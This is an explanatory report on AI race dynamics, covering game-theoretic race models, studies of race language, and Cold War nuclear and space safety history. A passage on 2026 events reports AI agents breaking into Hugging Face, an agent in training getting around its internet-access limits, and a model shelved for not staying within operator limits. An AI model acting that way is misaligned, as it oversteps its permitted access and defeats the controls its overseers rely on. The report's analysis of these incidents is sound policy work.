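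New legal limits on AI surveillance or autonomous weapons would be harder to pass, because Trump can veto them. The annual defence bill offers the best chance, since presidents are reluctant to reject the law that authorises military pay and programmes. The Senate is already looking at how the Pentagon buys AI, and The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Congress could use the defence bill to decide whether the armed forces may use AI for the two purposes that Anthropic refused to allow. Hegseth and Amodei tried to settle that question by contract, but a statute would settle it by public vote and bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

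## Does believing in a race make developers take more risk?

Jay Clayton was expressing a belief about rivals when he said that "the risk of not being first is high", and such beliefs can be wrong. A developer who expects to lose a race has a reason to skip safety tests, even if the rival is far behind or isn't racing at all. Game theorists have tried to work out when developers would act on that reason. Leaders in the nuclear and space programmes also acted several times on mistaken beliefs about what the other side was doing.

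### A worked example

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is given a random level of ability between 0 and a maximum, m. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

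A team gets 1 point if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0, teams don't care who wins. At e = 1, or full enmity, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how able anyone is, including itself. All n teams then face the same choice and settle on the same level of safety, s, where none of them would gain by changing alone. To find that level, imagine that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, d:

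- Its chance of winning rises by d/m. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the winner's AI works with probability s. The gain is d × s × e / m.
- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more likely to fail by d. The loss is d/n.

The team has no reason to change when the gain equals the loss, which gives:

s = m / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of m/n, where n is the number of teams. If m is 1, two teams each choose 0.5 and five teams each choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. If two teams both chose complete safety, each would still have an even chance of winning and would double its expected score. But either could then do better by lowering its safety a little.

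Adding teams increases the danger because each team is less likely to win, and so loses less by making its own AI less safe. A higher m reduces the danger because skipping a precaution rarely changes which team wins when abilities differ widely. At m = 2, two teams choose complete safety even with full enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know their own ability, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when m is 1:

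| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own ability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In the model, lower enmity between teams either reduces the danger or leaves it unchanged. The danger is greater when teams know their own ability than when they know nothing about anyone's, because a team that knows it is weak compensates by taking risks. When teams know everyone's ability, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, so a leader with a rival just behind it takes almost no precautions.

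The model assumes that teams know how many rivals they have and how much they would mind losing, but real developers have to guess. A lone team that wrongly believes it has one equal rival, whose success would be as bad as a disaster (full enmity), would choose a safety level of 0.5 when it could have chosen 1. If two teams that don't know their abilities assume full enmity when the right level is 0.5, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 50 per cent. Race language could raise the risk by leading developers to imagine rivals or to overestimate how bad losing would be.

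### Luck, laggards and safer technology

In the basic model, the highest score always wins, so a tiny shortcut can decide the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to this model. They vary "decisiveness", or how reliably a small performance advantage brings victory. When progress depends heavily on luck, cutting corners gains little, so states stay careful.

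The role of luck also affects whether states should keep their abilities secret. Two states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut back sharply on safety if they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of both sides' abilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In other races, openness makes a disaster less likely. A government that exaggerates how decisive AI will be could therefore take more risks and keep secrets it would do better to share.

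*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that decide over time whether to deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. In the model, safety research can raise the total risk. In one example with low enmity, the most powerful version of the technology causes a disaster more than 20 per cent of the times a state deploys it, so neither state does. Once researchers reduce that figure to just under 17 per cent, both states deploy it at every stage of the race, and a disaster becomes more likely overall. Any further improvement reduces the danger. Fully autonomous weapons might follow this pattern if armies that now hold back for fear of mistakes deploy them as soon as the error rate looks tolerable.

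The draft finds that the danger of a close race depends on how hostile the rivals are and whether the laggard could win. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too poor to win with, the laggard waits, and the danger grows as it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard has a real chance of winning, it gambles while it is behind and becomes more careful once it draws level. The common claim that close races are the most dangerous, which is also how Hatz summarises the draft, holds only in the first case. The United States and China distrust each other deeply, and Chinese models are only months behind, so on this model a modest American lead might be more dangerous than a tie.

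In more recent work, the decision to race depends partly on the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while both face the same risk of disaster. They can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Firms find it harder to agree on a slower pace when they can hide what their systems can do.

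### Where the models could be wrong

The most doubtful assumption is that there will be a single winner. Rivals and open models have so far caught up with each leading AI system within months, and the leaders all sell to the same customers. A company that comes second in such a market still earns money, so it has less reason to take risks than it would if second place earned nothing. The assumption would become realistic if AI systems began to improve themselves so fast that no rival could catch up with the leader.

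The basic model also treats safety only as a disadvantage to the developer. Some safety work delays a release, but customers pay for systems that follow instructions, and a company whose AI agents break into other firms' computers may lose business or face a lawsuit. Developers therefore have a financial reason for caution that the model leaves out.

The losing developer might also cause a disaster by releasing a dangerous system or losing control of one in testing, so it is too optimistic to assume that only the winner can. When Emery-Xu and colleagues account for the loser's carelessness, the danger increases, because neither side gets the full benefit of its own precautions.

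Finally, the teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once and then find out what happens. AI developers get warnings, such as an AI system escaping from a test, and can change course. The race models are therefore more useful for identifying what pushes developers towards risk than for predicting how much risk they will take, and the 50 and 80 per cent figures are not forecasts.

### Germany's bomb and the missile gap

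The American project to build an atomic bomb before Germany did was close to the case of the lone team with an imaginary rival. Germany began nuclear research in 1939, but in 1942 its army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time for the war, and the work stayed small. The Americans didn't know this. In November 1944 the American intelligence mission Alsos captured a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg, which indicated that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. General Groves wanted more proof, and the mission found it in Germany the following spring.

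The Manhattan Project continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team, left Los Alamos around the end of 1944 because the German threat had gone. He is the only scientist known to have quit for that reason. He later recalled that many of his colleagues simply wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Albert Einstein, who had signed the 1939 letter warning Roosevelt about a German bomb, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

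Belief in a German bomb explains the project's start much better than its continuation. By 1945 the government had other reasons to finish, including the war with Japan, the two billion dollars it had spent and the prospect of rivalry with the Soviet Union. Stafford and colleagues write that fear of Germany contributed to the decision to go ahead with the bomb despite the physicist Edward Teller's earlier worry that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. But Germany surrendered before the first test, so fear of its bomb cannot explain the decision to carry out that test.

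The "missile gap" of the late 1950s began with a Soviet bluff. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, claimed that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping to convince the Americans they couldn't compete. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959, and Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that when American officials learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

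After correcting the mistake, the United States still went on to deploy about 1,000 intercontinental missiles during the 1960s. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, admitted in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He had planned for what the Soviet Union might build next, and it did later build a huge force. The missile gap is good evidence that a false belief can speed up a weapons programme, and that the programme can outlast the belief. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a country can build more missiles without building them carelessly.

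### The Moon race and prestige

Prestige was a major reason for going to the Moon, as the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart emphasises in the space-race study that Hatz reviewed. After the Soviet Union put a man in orbit in April 1961, Kennedy asked his vice-president to find a space programme that "promises dramatic results in which we could win". The next year he privately told NASA's head that he wasn't that interested in space. A Moon landing was a useful goal because it was so far beyond either side's existing rockets that the Soviet lead hardly mattered.

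In May 1961 Kennedy announced the goal of landing a man on the Moon. Soviet leaders did not approve a programme to do the same until August 1964, so for more than three years the United States was pursuing a goal that its rival had not officially adopted. Soviet engineers had wanted to go to the Moon anyway, but the American programme helped them get approval. This is probably the clearest case in which one government's belief in a race helped to create it.

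A prestige race also fits Armstrong's single-winner assumption better than commercial competition in AI does, because few people remember who came second. Prestige could therefore be a dangerous motive in AI, because a company or a president might want to announce superintelligence first even if finishing a few months later would make no difference to security. But a public disaster would also damage prestige, which gives a government some reason to be careful.

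### Experiments on races and race language

Few experiments have tested whether talk of a race changes behaviour, and the best recent laboratory study tested a slightly different question. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers played a game about developing AI. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. But the more often a player chose Unsafe, the more likely they were to suffer a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. After five rounds, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round.

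The researchers found no difference in how safely people played at 90 per cent and at 60 per cent, although they had predicted safer play at 90. A player's general attitude to risk, measured separately, did not predict the choice either. The researchers then looked for other patterns in nearly 2,900 decisions by 338 people. After an opponent chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were roughly 80 to 90 per cent higher, other things being equal. Players who fell behind also took more risks, although that result was statistically weaker and depended on what they had done in the previous round.

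These patterns fit the idea that fear of losing leads to recklessness, but the researchers found them only after their predictions had failed, so somebody should repeat the experiment. The experiment also can't show the effect of race language, because every pair played under the same race rules. The setback hurt only the player who caused it, so the game provides little evidence about how people treat a danger to everyone.

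The nearest test of race language itself is a survey of American opinion by Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*. Everyone in one part of the survey read that leading analysts believed a US-China AI arms race was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles, which either urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China, quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, or quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

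The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that the article about staying ahead did little to change anyone's views. The Musk article reduced agreement with more spending on military AI by 27 per cent, while the Hawking article had no clear effect. Many people saw no conflict between military investment and cooperation with China and weakly supported both. Even those who read no article had been told about an arms race. Race language may have had its whole effect before the articles appeared, and the experiment can't show how people would have answered without it.

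In a randomised online experiment in China, *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China*, people who read about American sanctions or competition in AI were more willing to share personal data with private companies than people who saw no reminder of the rivalry. This suggests that talk of a race can weaken support for privacy protection, although privacy is a different matter from the safety of frontier models.

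Polls show that race language has not persuaded most Americans to give up safety rules, though many want their country to lead. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, a Gallup survey by Vigers and Lall, found that 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep such rules even if development slowed, while 9 per cent preferred speed. When Change Research named China as the rival in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* in April 2026, a majority still preferred stricter rules. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 per cent of Americans said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and three times as many people thought China was ahead as thought the United States was.

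None of these studies tested the officials and company heads who decide how much risk to take. They know more than the public and have more to gain from winning, so they could react quite differently.

### The case that the race story fulfils itself

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has worked on AI risk for more than a decade, calls the race to superintelligence a dangerous fiction. He argues that the public evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence is weak, and that an American race in response could cause China to start. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing would also make it much harder for the two countries to cooperate on essential safety research, and would probably encourage secrecy.

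The race story helps win political support in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, describing what she calls an open secret there: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on winning the AI race and said the way to beat China was to innovate faster and avoid European-style regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites this as an example of how the race story limits what regulators attempt at home and leaves international agreements without force.

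However, the story of a race may be partly true even though it is useful to lobbyists. DeepSeek's founder had his own reasons for pursuing AGI, and Chinese companies would want to match OpenAI whatever American senators said. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument therefore explains commercial competition less well than it supports the case against a government crash programme, which Beijing would notice and might copy, as Moscow copied the Moon landing goal.

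Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, as the racers believe, that same power would make the race self-defeating. A rival who was about to lose would have good reason to attack before the project succeeded. A leader in a hurry would be more likely to lose control of the system. If the project worked, whoever controlled it might have enough power to overthrow democracy in their own country.

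Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Each side would prefer that both hold back, but will race if it doubts that the other is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Armstrong's model suggests that which description fits depends partly on enmity. With full enmity and m = 1, either of two teams would exploit the other's restraint, but at half enmity both choose complete safety without any agreement. An official who describes a rival's victory as the end of the nation is in effect assuming full enmity.

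*The Manhattan Trap* is weakest in assuming that leaders believe in all three dangers as firmly as they believe in the benefits of winning the race. A president who expects superintelligence to be powerful and obedient, and doubts that China would attack, would still want to win.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Supporters of racing reply that somebody will build superintelligence in any case, and that a careful developer with a lead can slow down at the dangerous moment. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of a year or two would leave enough time for this, but a month or two would not. Supporters also argue that if careful developers stopped, only less careful ones would remain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns, although few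 of the projects had the resources to reach the frontier.

Armstrong's model supports this reply up to a point. When every team knows everyone's ability, the leader's safety rises with the size of its lead. But the lead in that model comes from luck, whereas a real country has to race to get one and may skip precautions on the way. Its rival can also see the lead growing and respond with more money, espionage or the kind of gamble that Stafford and colleagues describe. A lead therefore helps safety most if the developer had it before the race began.

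Several decisions in 2026 allow a rough test of both arguments. Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic was founded by people who worried about AI safety, so this is strong evidence that competition can make even a cautious company accept more risk. It also fits the argument that a lead leaves room for caution, because the company might still pause if it were far enough ahead. But its closest competitors are American, and the same pressure would exist without any nuclear analogy.

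However, two developers paused some of their work in summer 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

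OpenAI paused again in September, this time more broadly, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). It then shelved a model planned for release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the model had not reliably stayed within the limits its operators set.

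Both companies paused without waiting for China to stop, so developers who believe in a race can still show restraint. But pausing put them at little competitive disadvantage, since two weeks is about an eighth of the four months by which open models have recently trailed closed ones. The companies also had business reasons to act, because an AI system that ignores its instructions can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. And they paused after the break-ins had happened. A lead is supposed to give developers time to find such problems first, but the companies had been ahead in the months before the break-ins and had not used that time to prevent them.

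On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, evaluators could make a slower pace easier to sustain by making it harder for competitors to hide what their systems can do. Amodei also wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible, which conflicts with a slower pace if the only way to enlarge the lead is to speed up.

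Trump showed little interest in using the US lead over China to slow down for safety. After his September summit with Xi Jinping, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (September 2026). His government had suspended Claude Fable 5 for foreign users in June, so it will stop a particular model over a specific danger. But it has not said how large a lead would justify a general slowdown, or what safety work should happen during one. Without those answers, any time gained on China is treated as a lead to protect, and developers can't tell when the lead is large enough to slow down.

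## What happened to safety and oversight in the nuclear and space programmes?

During the Cold War, American and Soviet managers sometimes took risks to avoid coming second, as the race models predict. But haste was only one cause of the harm that the nuclear and space programmes did. The main American nuclear regulator also promoted the industry, and officials in both countries hid accidents and experiments from the people who had most reason to know about them.

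### A regulator with an industry to promote

After 1954 the AEC both promoted and regulated private nuclear power while continuing to make bombs. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946*, an official history, calls these roles "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". The rush to develop nuclear power came more from rivalry with the Soviet Union than from any shortage of electricity. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries in need of energy would drift towards the Soviet Union if the Soviets won. In 1955 another commissioner, Willard Libby, said the great hazard was that unnecessary regulation would kill nuclear power at birth.

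The AEC soon had to choose between its roles. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a more complex type than engineers were used to, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside panel of safety experts replied that it didn't have enough information to say the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The commissioners granted a construction permit anyway, reasoning that engineers could settle the open questions before the plant started up. They were also reluctant to release the panel's report, and in 1957 Congress required the panel to publish its advice on licences. On 5 October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in the finished reactor and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was injured. The panel hadn't predicted that fault, but it had been right that the AEC knew too little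 about the design.

The AEC could be just as protective of ordinary reactors. In 1964 and 1965 its scientists updated a study of the worst accident they could imagine and found that such an accident might contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania. The AEC did not publish the update until 1973.

By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) should not both promote and regulate it, according to *Our History* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the AEC (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The NRC took over regulation in January 1975. The AEC's other work went to a research agency that became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

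After the split, the agency that ran the weapons plants still oversaw them. In June 1989 FBI agents raided one of them, Rocky Flats near Denver, on suspicion of environmental crimes. The contractor, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty and paid an $18.5 million fine. The contrast with civilian reactors is some evidence for separating the two jobs, though the weapons plants were also older and more secret.

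Separation did not guarantee competent oversight. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut off emergency cooling water too soon, but recovered in time. Although the incident was not classified, neither the manufacturer nor the NRC effectively warned the operators of similar plants. In March 1979 the same sequence melted about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island.

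National rivalry gave AEC commissioners a patriotic reason to favour speed when their duties to promote and regulate nuclear energy clashed, but it did not create that conflict of interest. The Federal Aviation Administration was legally required to both promote and police air travel until 1996, although no one claimed that national survival depended on airlines.

### Fallout and the radiation experiments

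Between 1951 and 1962 the United States exploded about 100 nuclear devices above ground in Nevada. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) warned makers of photographic film in advance, because fallout could fog their film, but did not warn parents that radioactive iodine was getting into milk. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that the iodine might eventually cause 10,000 to 75,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer, a disease that doctors can usually treat. When thousands of sheep died near the test site in 1953, the AEC blamed malnutrition, and the ranchers lost their lawsuit. A federal judge ruled in 1982 that the government had deceived the court in that case, but an appeals court reversed him.

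The tests had a military purpose, and some facts about them would have helped Soviet weapon designers. It is much harder to find a security reason for the AEC's secrecy about experiments on people. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the American bomb programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how much of it the body retains, mostly without telling them what it was. The results helped set safety limits for workers. A 1947 AEC memo, quoted in Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994), called for documents on human experiments to be kept secret if they "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

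President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate, and it published its findings in October 1995. The *ACHRE Report* confirms that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) kept wartime experiments secret out of concern for public opinion and lawsuits, even where officials did not invoke national security. In the early 1970s, officials were still citing bad publicity as a reason to withhold details of the plutonium injections. Researchers used a cover story to collect the bones of stillborn infants to measure fallout. In 1947 the AEC adopted a requirement for informed consent but kept it secret.

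The government had also deliberately released radioactive material into the open air. Congressional auditors knew of 13 such releases in late 1993, and a fuller search then found far more. According to the Los Angeles Times (1995), these included about 250 near Pueblo Indian land in New Mexico, which the government did not fully disclose until 1994.

The committee accepted that some secrecy had been justified, and found that after about 1950 agencies had very rarely classified the mere existence of research on people. But AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes its conclusion that the initial secrecy and later dishonesty had probably done more damage than the radiation. That judgement concerns the experiments and deliberate releases, not the much larger doses from weapons tests.

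### Kyshtym and Chernobyl

Fewer people in the Soviet Union could force a disclosure. On 29 September 1957 a tank of liquid waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals, near Kyshtym, after its cooling failed. Radioactive material settled on a strip of land about 300 kilometres long. Over the next year and a half the authorities moved more than 10,000 people without telling them why, and many had eaten contaminated food for months before they were moved.

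The Soviet government did not admit the explosion until 1989. The CIA had picked up reports of it by about 1960 but said nothing publicly. When Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, described the disaster in a British magazine in 1976, the head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed the story as rubbish. American officials may have kept quiet to protect their intelligence sources or their own nuclear industry. Despite the rivalry, they did not expose a Soviet accident that other countries with similar waste tanks could have learned from.

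The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 involved a more complicated failure to pass on information. Control rods slow a reactor by absorbing neutrons. Most of Chernobyl's rods had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part, and when a rod was fully raised, there was water beneath the graphite. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so when a fully raised rod was lowered, the graphite replaced the water and briefly sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core. In the wrong conditions, an emergency shutdown could therefore increase the reactor's power.

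Engineers at Ignalina, a plant of the same type in Lithuania, found this flaw in 1983. According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the IAEA's international safety advisers, the chief design engineer told the other plants and promised to change the rods but did not do so. The plants did not adopt the precautions he suggested either, apparently because many people believed the dangerous conditions would never arise. So the designers had not hidden the flaw from the plants, but nobody turned the warning into instructions for the operators.

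The operators also did not know that raising too many rods made the whole reactor unstable. They thought the minimum number of rods in the core was there to keep the power evenly spread. The equipment that calculated how close they were to that minimum stood about 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each reading.

At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the operators. Valery Legasov, the leading Soviet scientist there, told reporters that the designer's only guilt was failing to foresee "the awkward and silly acts of the operators", the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. The delegation did not mention the rods, and Soviet experts first acknowledged the flaw the following year. In 1992 the advisers withdrew much of their earlier criticism of the operators, but still faulted them for improvising when they could not reach the test's planned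 power level. *Sequence of Events*, by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, also gives both causes, stating that the operators broke procedures and that nobody had told them the test could make the reactor explode.

### Soyuz 1

The clearest case of schedule pressure is the death of the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov. By early 1967 the Soviet Union had gone almost two years without a crewed flight, while NASA had flown ten. The Soviet Union had attempted three uncrewed test flights of its new spacecraft, Soyuz. The first spacecraft failed to line up for its return and was destroyed. The second exploded on the launch pad. Recovery teams pulled the third from the bottom of a lake with a hole in its heat shield.

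Soviet leaders wanted a success in time for May Day and the fiftieth anniversary of the revolution. According to The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, most of the engineers recommended going straight to a crewed flight. Three officials objected at different stages, but the majority at each meeting outvoted them. General Nikolai Kamanin, who trained the cosmonauts, said in a radio interview that unnecessary haste had killed the Apollo 1 astronauts that January and that the Soviet Union was in no such hurry.

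Komarov took off on 23 April 1967. One of his solar panels failed to open and a navigation sensor clouded over, so mission control brought him home early. The main parachute then stuck in its container, and the reserve tangled with a small parachute that should already have come away. The capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometres an hour.

None of the three objectors had thought of the parachute. Four drop tests had not revealed the fault. The test flights had not revealed it either, because the only capsule to come down had a hole that equalised the air pressure and kept the parachute container from jamming. A test flight with an intact capsule might have revealed the problem, but the leaders' deadline left no time for one. A second Soyuz was supposed to follow with three more cosmonauts. According to The Space Review, its parachute would have jammed too, almost certainly killing all four.

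Smithsonian magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* cites notes by Vasily Mishin, the head of the design bureau, in which Komarov himself presses for an early crewed flight. The popular account, that the Kremlin forced a reluctant pilot into a capsule everyone knew was doomed, is wrong. Cosmonauts had taken large risks before and returned safely, and a deadline is more dangerous when the people who could object to it also want to fly.

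### Valentin Bondarenko and Apollo 1

On 23 March 1961 Valentin Bondarenko, at 24 the youngest of the first cosmonauts, was finishing ten days alone in a pressure chamber in Moscow. He took off his medical sensors, cleaned his skin with cotton wool soaked in alcohol and threw the wool away without looking. It landed on a hot plate and caught fire, and the fire spread immediately to his suit because the chamber's air was rich in oxygen. The doctor on duty could not open the door until the pressure inside had fallen, which took at least several minutes.

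Oberg (1988), in *Uncovering Soviet Disasters*, pieced the story together from Soviet and émigré accounts, which disagree on some details. The Soviet journalist Yaroslav Golovanov wrote that Bondarenko died eight hours later and kept saying nobody else was to blame. A surgeon recalled that a burned airman treated under a false name, almost certainly Bondarenko, lived for sixteen hours. Three weeks after the fire, the defence minister signed a top secret order to provide for Bondarenko's family. A cosmonaut's 1977 memoir described "young Valentin" without hinting that he was dead. In April 1986, Golovanov's articles in *Izvestia* told the Soviet public what had happened.

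By then an oxygen fire had also killed three Americans. On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in the first Apollo spacecraft, on top of an unfuelled rocket. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure. A wire sparked below the crew's feet, and flames filled the cabin in about ten seconds, according to Scientific American's *Apollo 1*. The hatch opened inwards, so the pressure of the fire held it shut.

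Oberg says both chambers contained materials that burned fiercely in oxygen, and neither had a quick way out or effective fire-fighting equipment. He argues that just knowing about Bondarenko might have saved the Apollo crew.

NASA, however, already had warnings of its own. Charles counts at least seven earlier oxygen-related fires in American test facilities in *Could the CIA have prevented the Apollo 1 fire?* Three happened during tests of Apollo's own life-support equipment, and another killed two Navy divers in 1965. NASA had debated using pure oxygen and chose it to save weight. Four days after the Apollo fire, two Air Force technicians died in another pure-oxygen chamber, so the lesson had still not reached everyone who needed it. NASA was also slow to learn from Soviet failures that it did know about. After three cosmonauts died in 1971 when their capsule lost air, Soviet crews began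 to wear pressure suits for launch and landing, but Shuttle crews did not get similar protection until after the *Challenger* disaster in 1986.

Charles is probably right that NASA would not have redesigned the spacecraft. Disclosure had a somewhat better chance of changing the ground test, because the high-pressure oxygen was part of a test procedure, which could be changed without adding weight to the vehicle. Astronauts had some influence, and a cosmonaut's death might have impressed them more than a fire in an equipment test. But this is speculation about people who had ignored seven warnings. Soviet secrecy certainly denied NASA a chance to learn, though there is no good evidence that NASA would have taken it.

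Schedule pressure explains the Apollo 1 fire less well than it explains the Soyuz 1 crash. The fire broke out during a countdown rehearsal that NASA had never classed as dangerous, because the rocket had no fuel. NASA did not skip a safety test to save time, and the astronaut Frank Borman told Congress that the cause was a failure of imagination. NASA was in a hurry, though, and in 1965 a team under General Samuel Phillips, the programme's director, had criticised the contractor's poor workmanship. Most of Congress heard of that criticism only after the fire.

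### Rickover's reactors, weapon locks and the Apollo redesign

The US Navy's reactor programme was military, secret and in direct competition with the Soviet Union. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran it for more than three decades until 1982, also held a post in the AEC, so he both built the reactors and judged their safety. Formally, this was the same conflict of interest the AEC had, yet the US Navy has a far better reactor safety record than the Soviet Navy. In July 1961 a coolant pipe failed on K-19, a new Soviet submarine with no backup cooling system. Eight of the men who went in to improvise one died of radiation sickness within weeks.

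Rickover personally interviewed the officers who would run his reactors and made them learn the physics as well as the procedures, the kind of knowledge Chernobyl's operators lacked. Captains had to report problems directly to him. His office was responsible for each reactor from design to disposal, so nobody could pass a fault on to another department. He also sailed on the first trials of most of his submarines. His methods did not protect the rest of the vessel. In April 1963 the submarine *Thresher* sank with 129 people on board, probably after a seawater pipe burst and the reactor shut down. The Navy responded with strict new rules for checking hulls and pipes.

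The locks on American nuclear weapons came from outside the armed forces. In 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured bases in Europe and found American bombs on allied aircraft, guarded only by a single American sentry. Weapons laboratories developed a lock that kept a bomb from working without a code, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. Commanders worried that the locks would cause delays in wartime, and the Navy kept them off its submarine missiles for the rest of the Cold War. The Joint Committee was usually enthusiastic about nuclear technology, but here its access to secrets let it find a danger that the armed forces had accepted.

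After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA flew no astronauts for almost 21 months. It designed a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, removed much of the flammable material and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad. It still landed astronauts on the Moon by Kennedy's deadline. The pause put NASA at less of a disadvantage than it might have, because the Soviet Union also stopped crewed flights for 18 months after Komarov's death. Even so, Apollo is good evidence that a programme can stop for safety and still win.

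The improvement did not last. The night before *Challenger*'s launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that cold weather could weaken the seals. Their managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died.

In all three successes, someone with authority knew about the danger and could insist on a remedy. Public openness mattered less than one might expect, since the naval reactors and the weapon locks were both secret. Rickover's crews and NASA's astronauts belonged to the organisations that put them at risk, and their deaths could stop a programme. Patients in an experiment, or villagers downwind of a waste tank, had no such influence. A secret programme can learn to protect its own members, but outsiders depend on someone telling them what has happened.

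### Decades without an accidental explosion

No accident with a nuclear weapon has ever caused a nuclear explosion. This might be because the people in charge were very good at safety, or because they were lucky.

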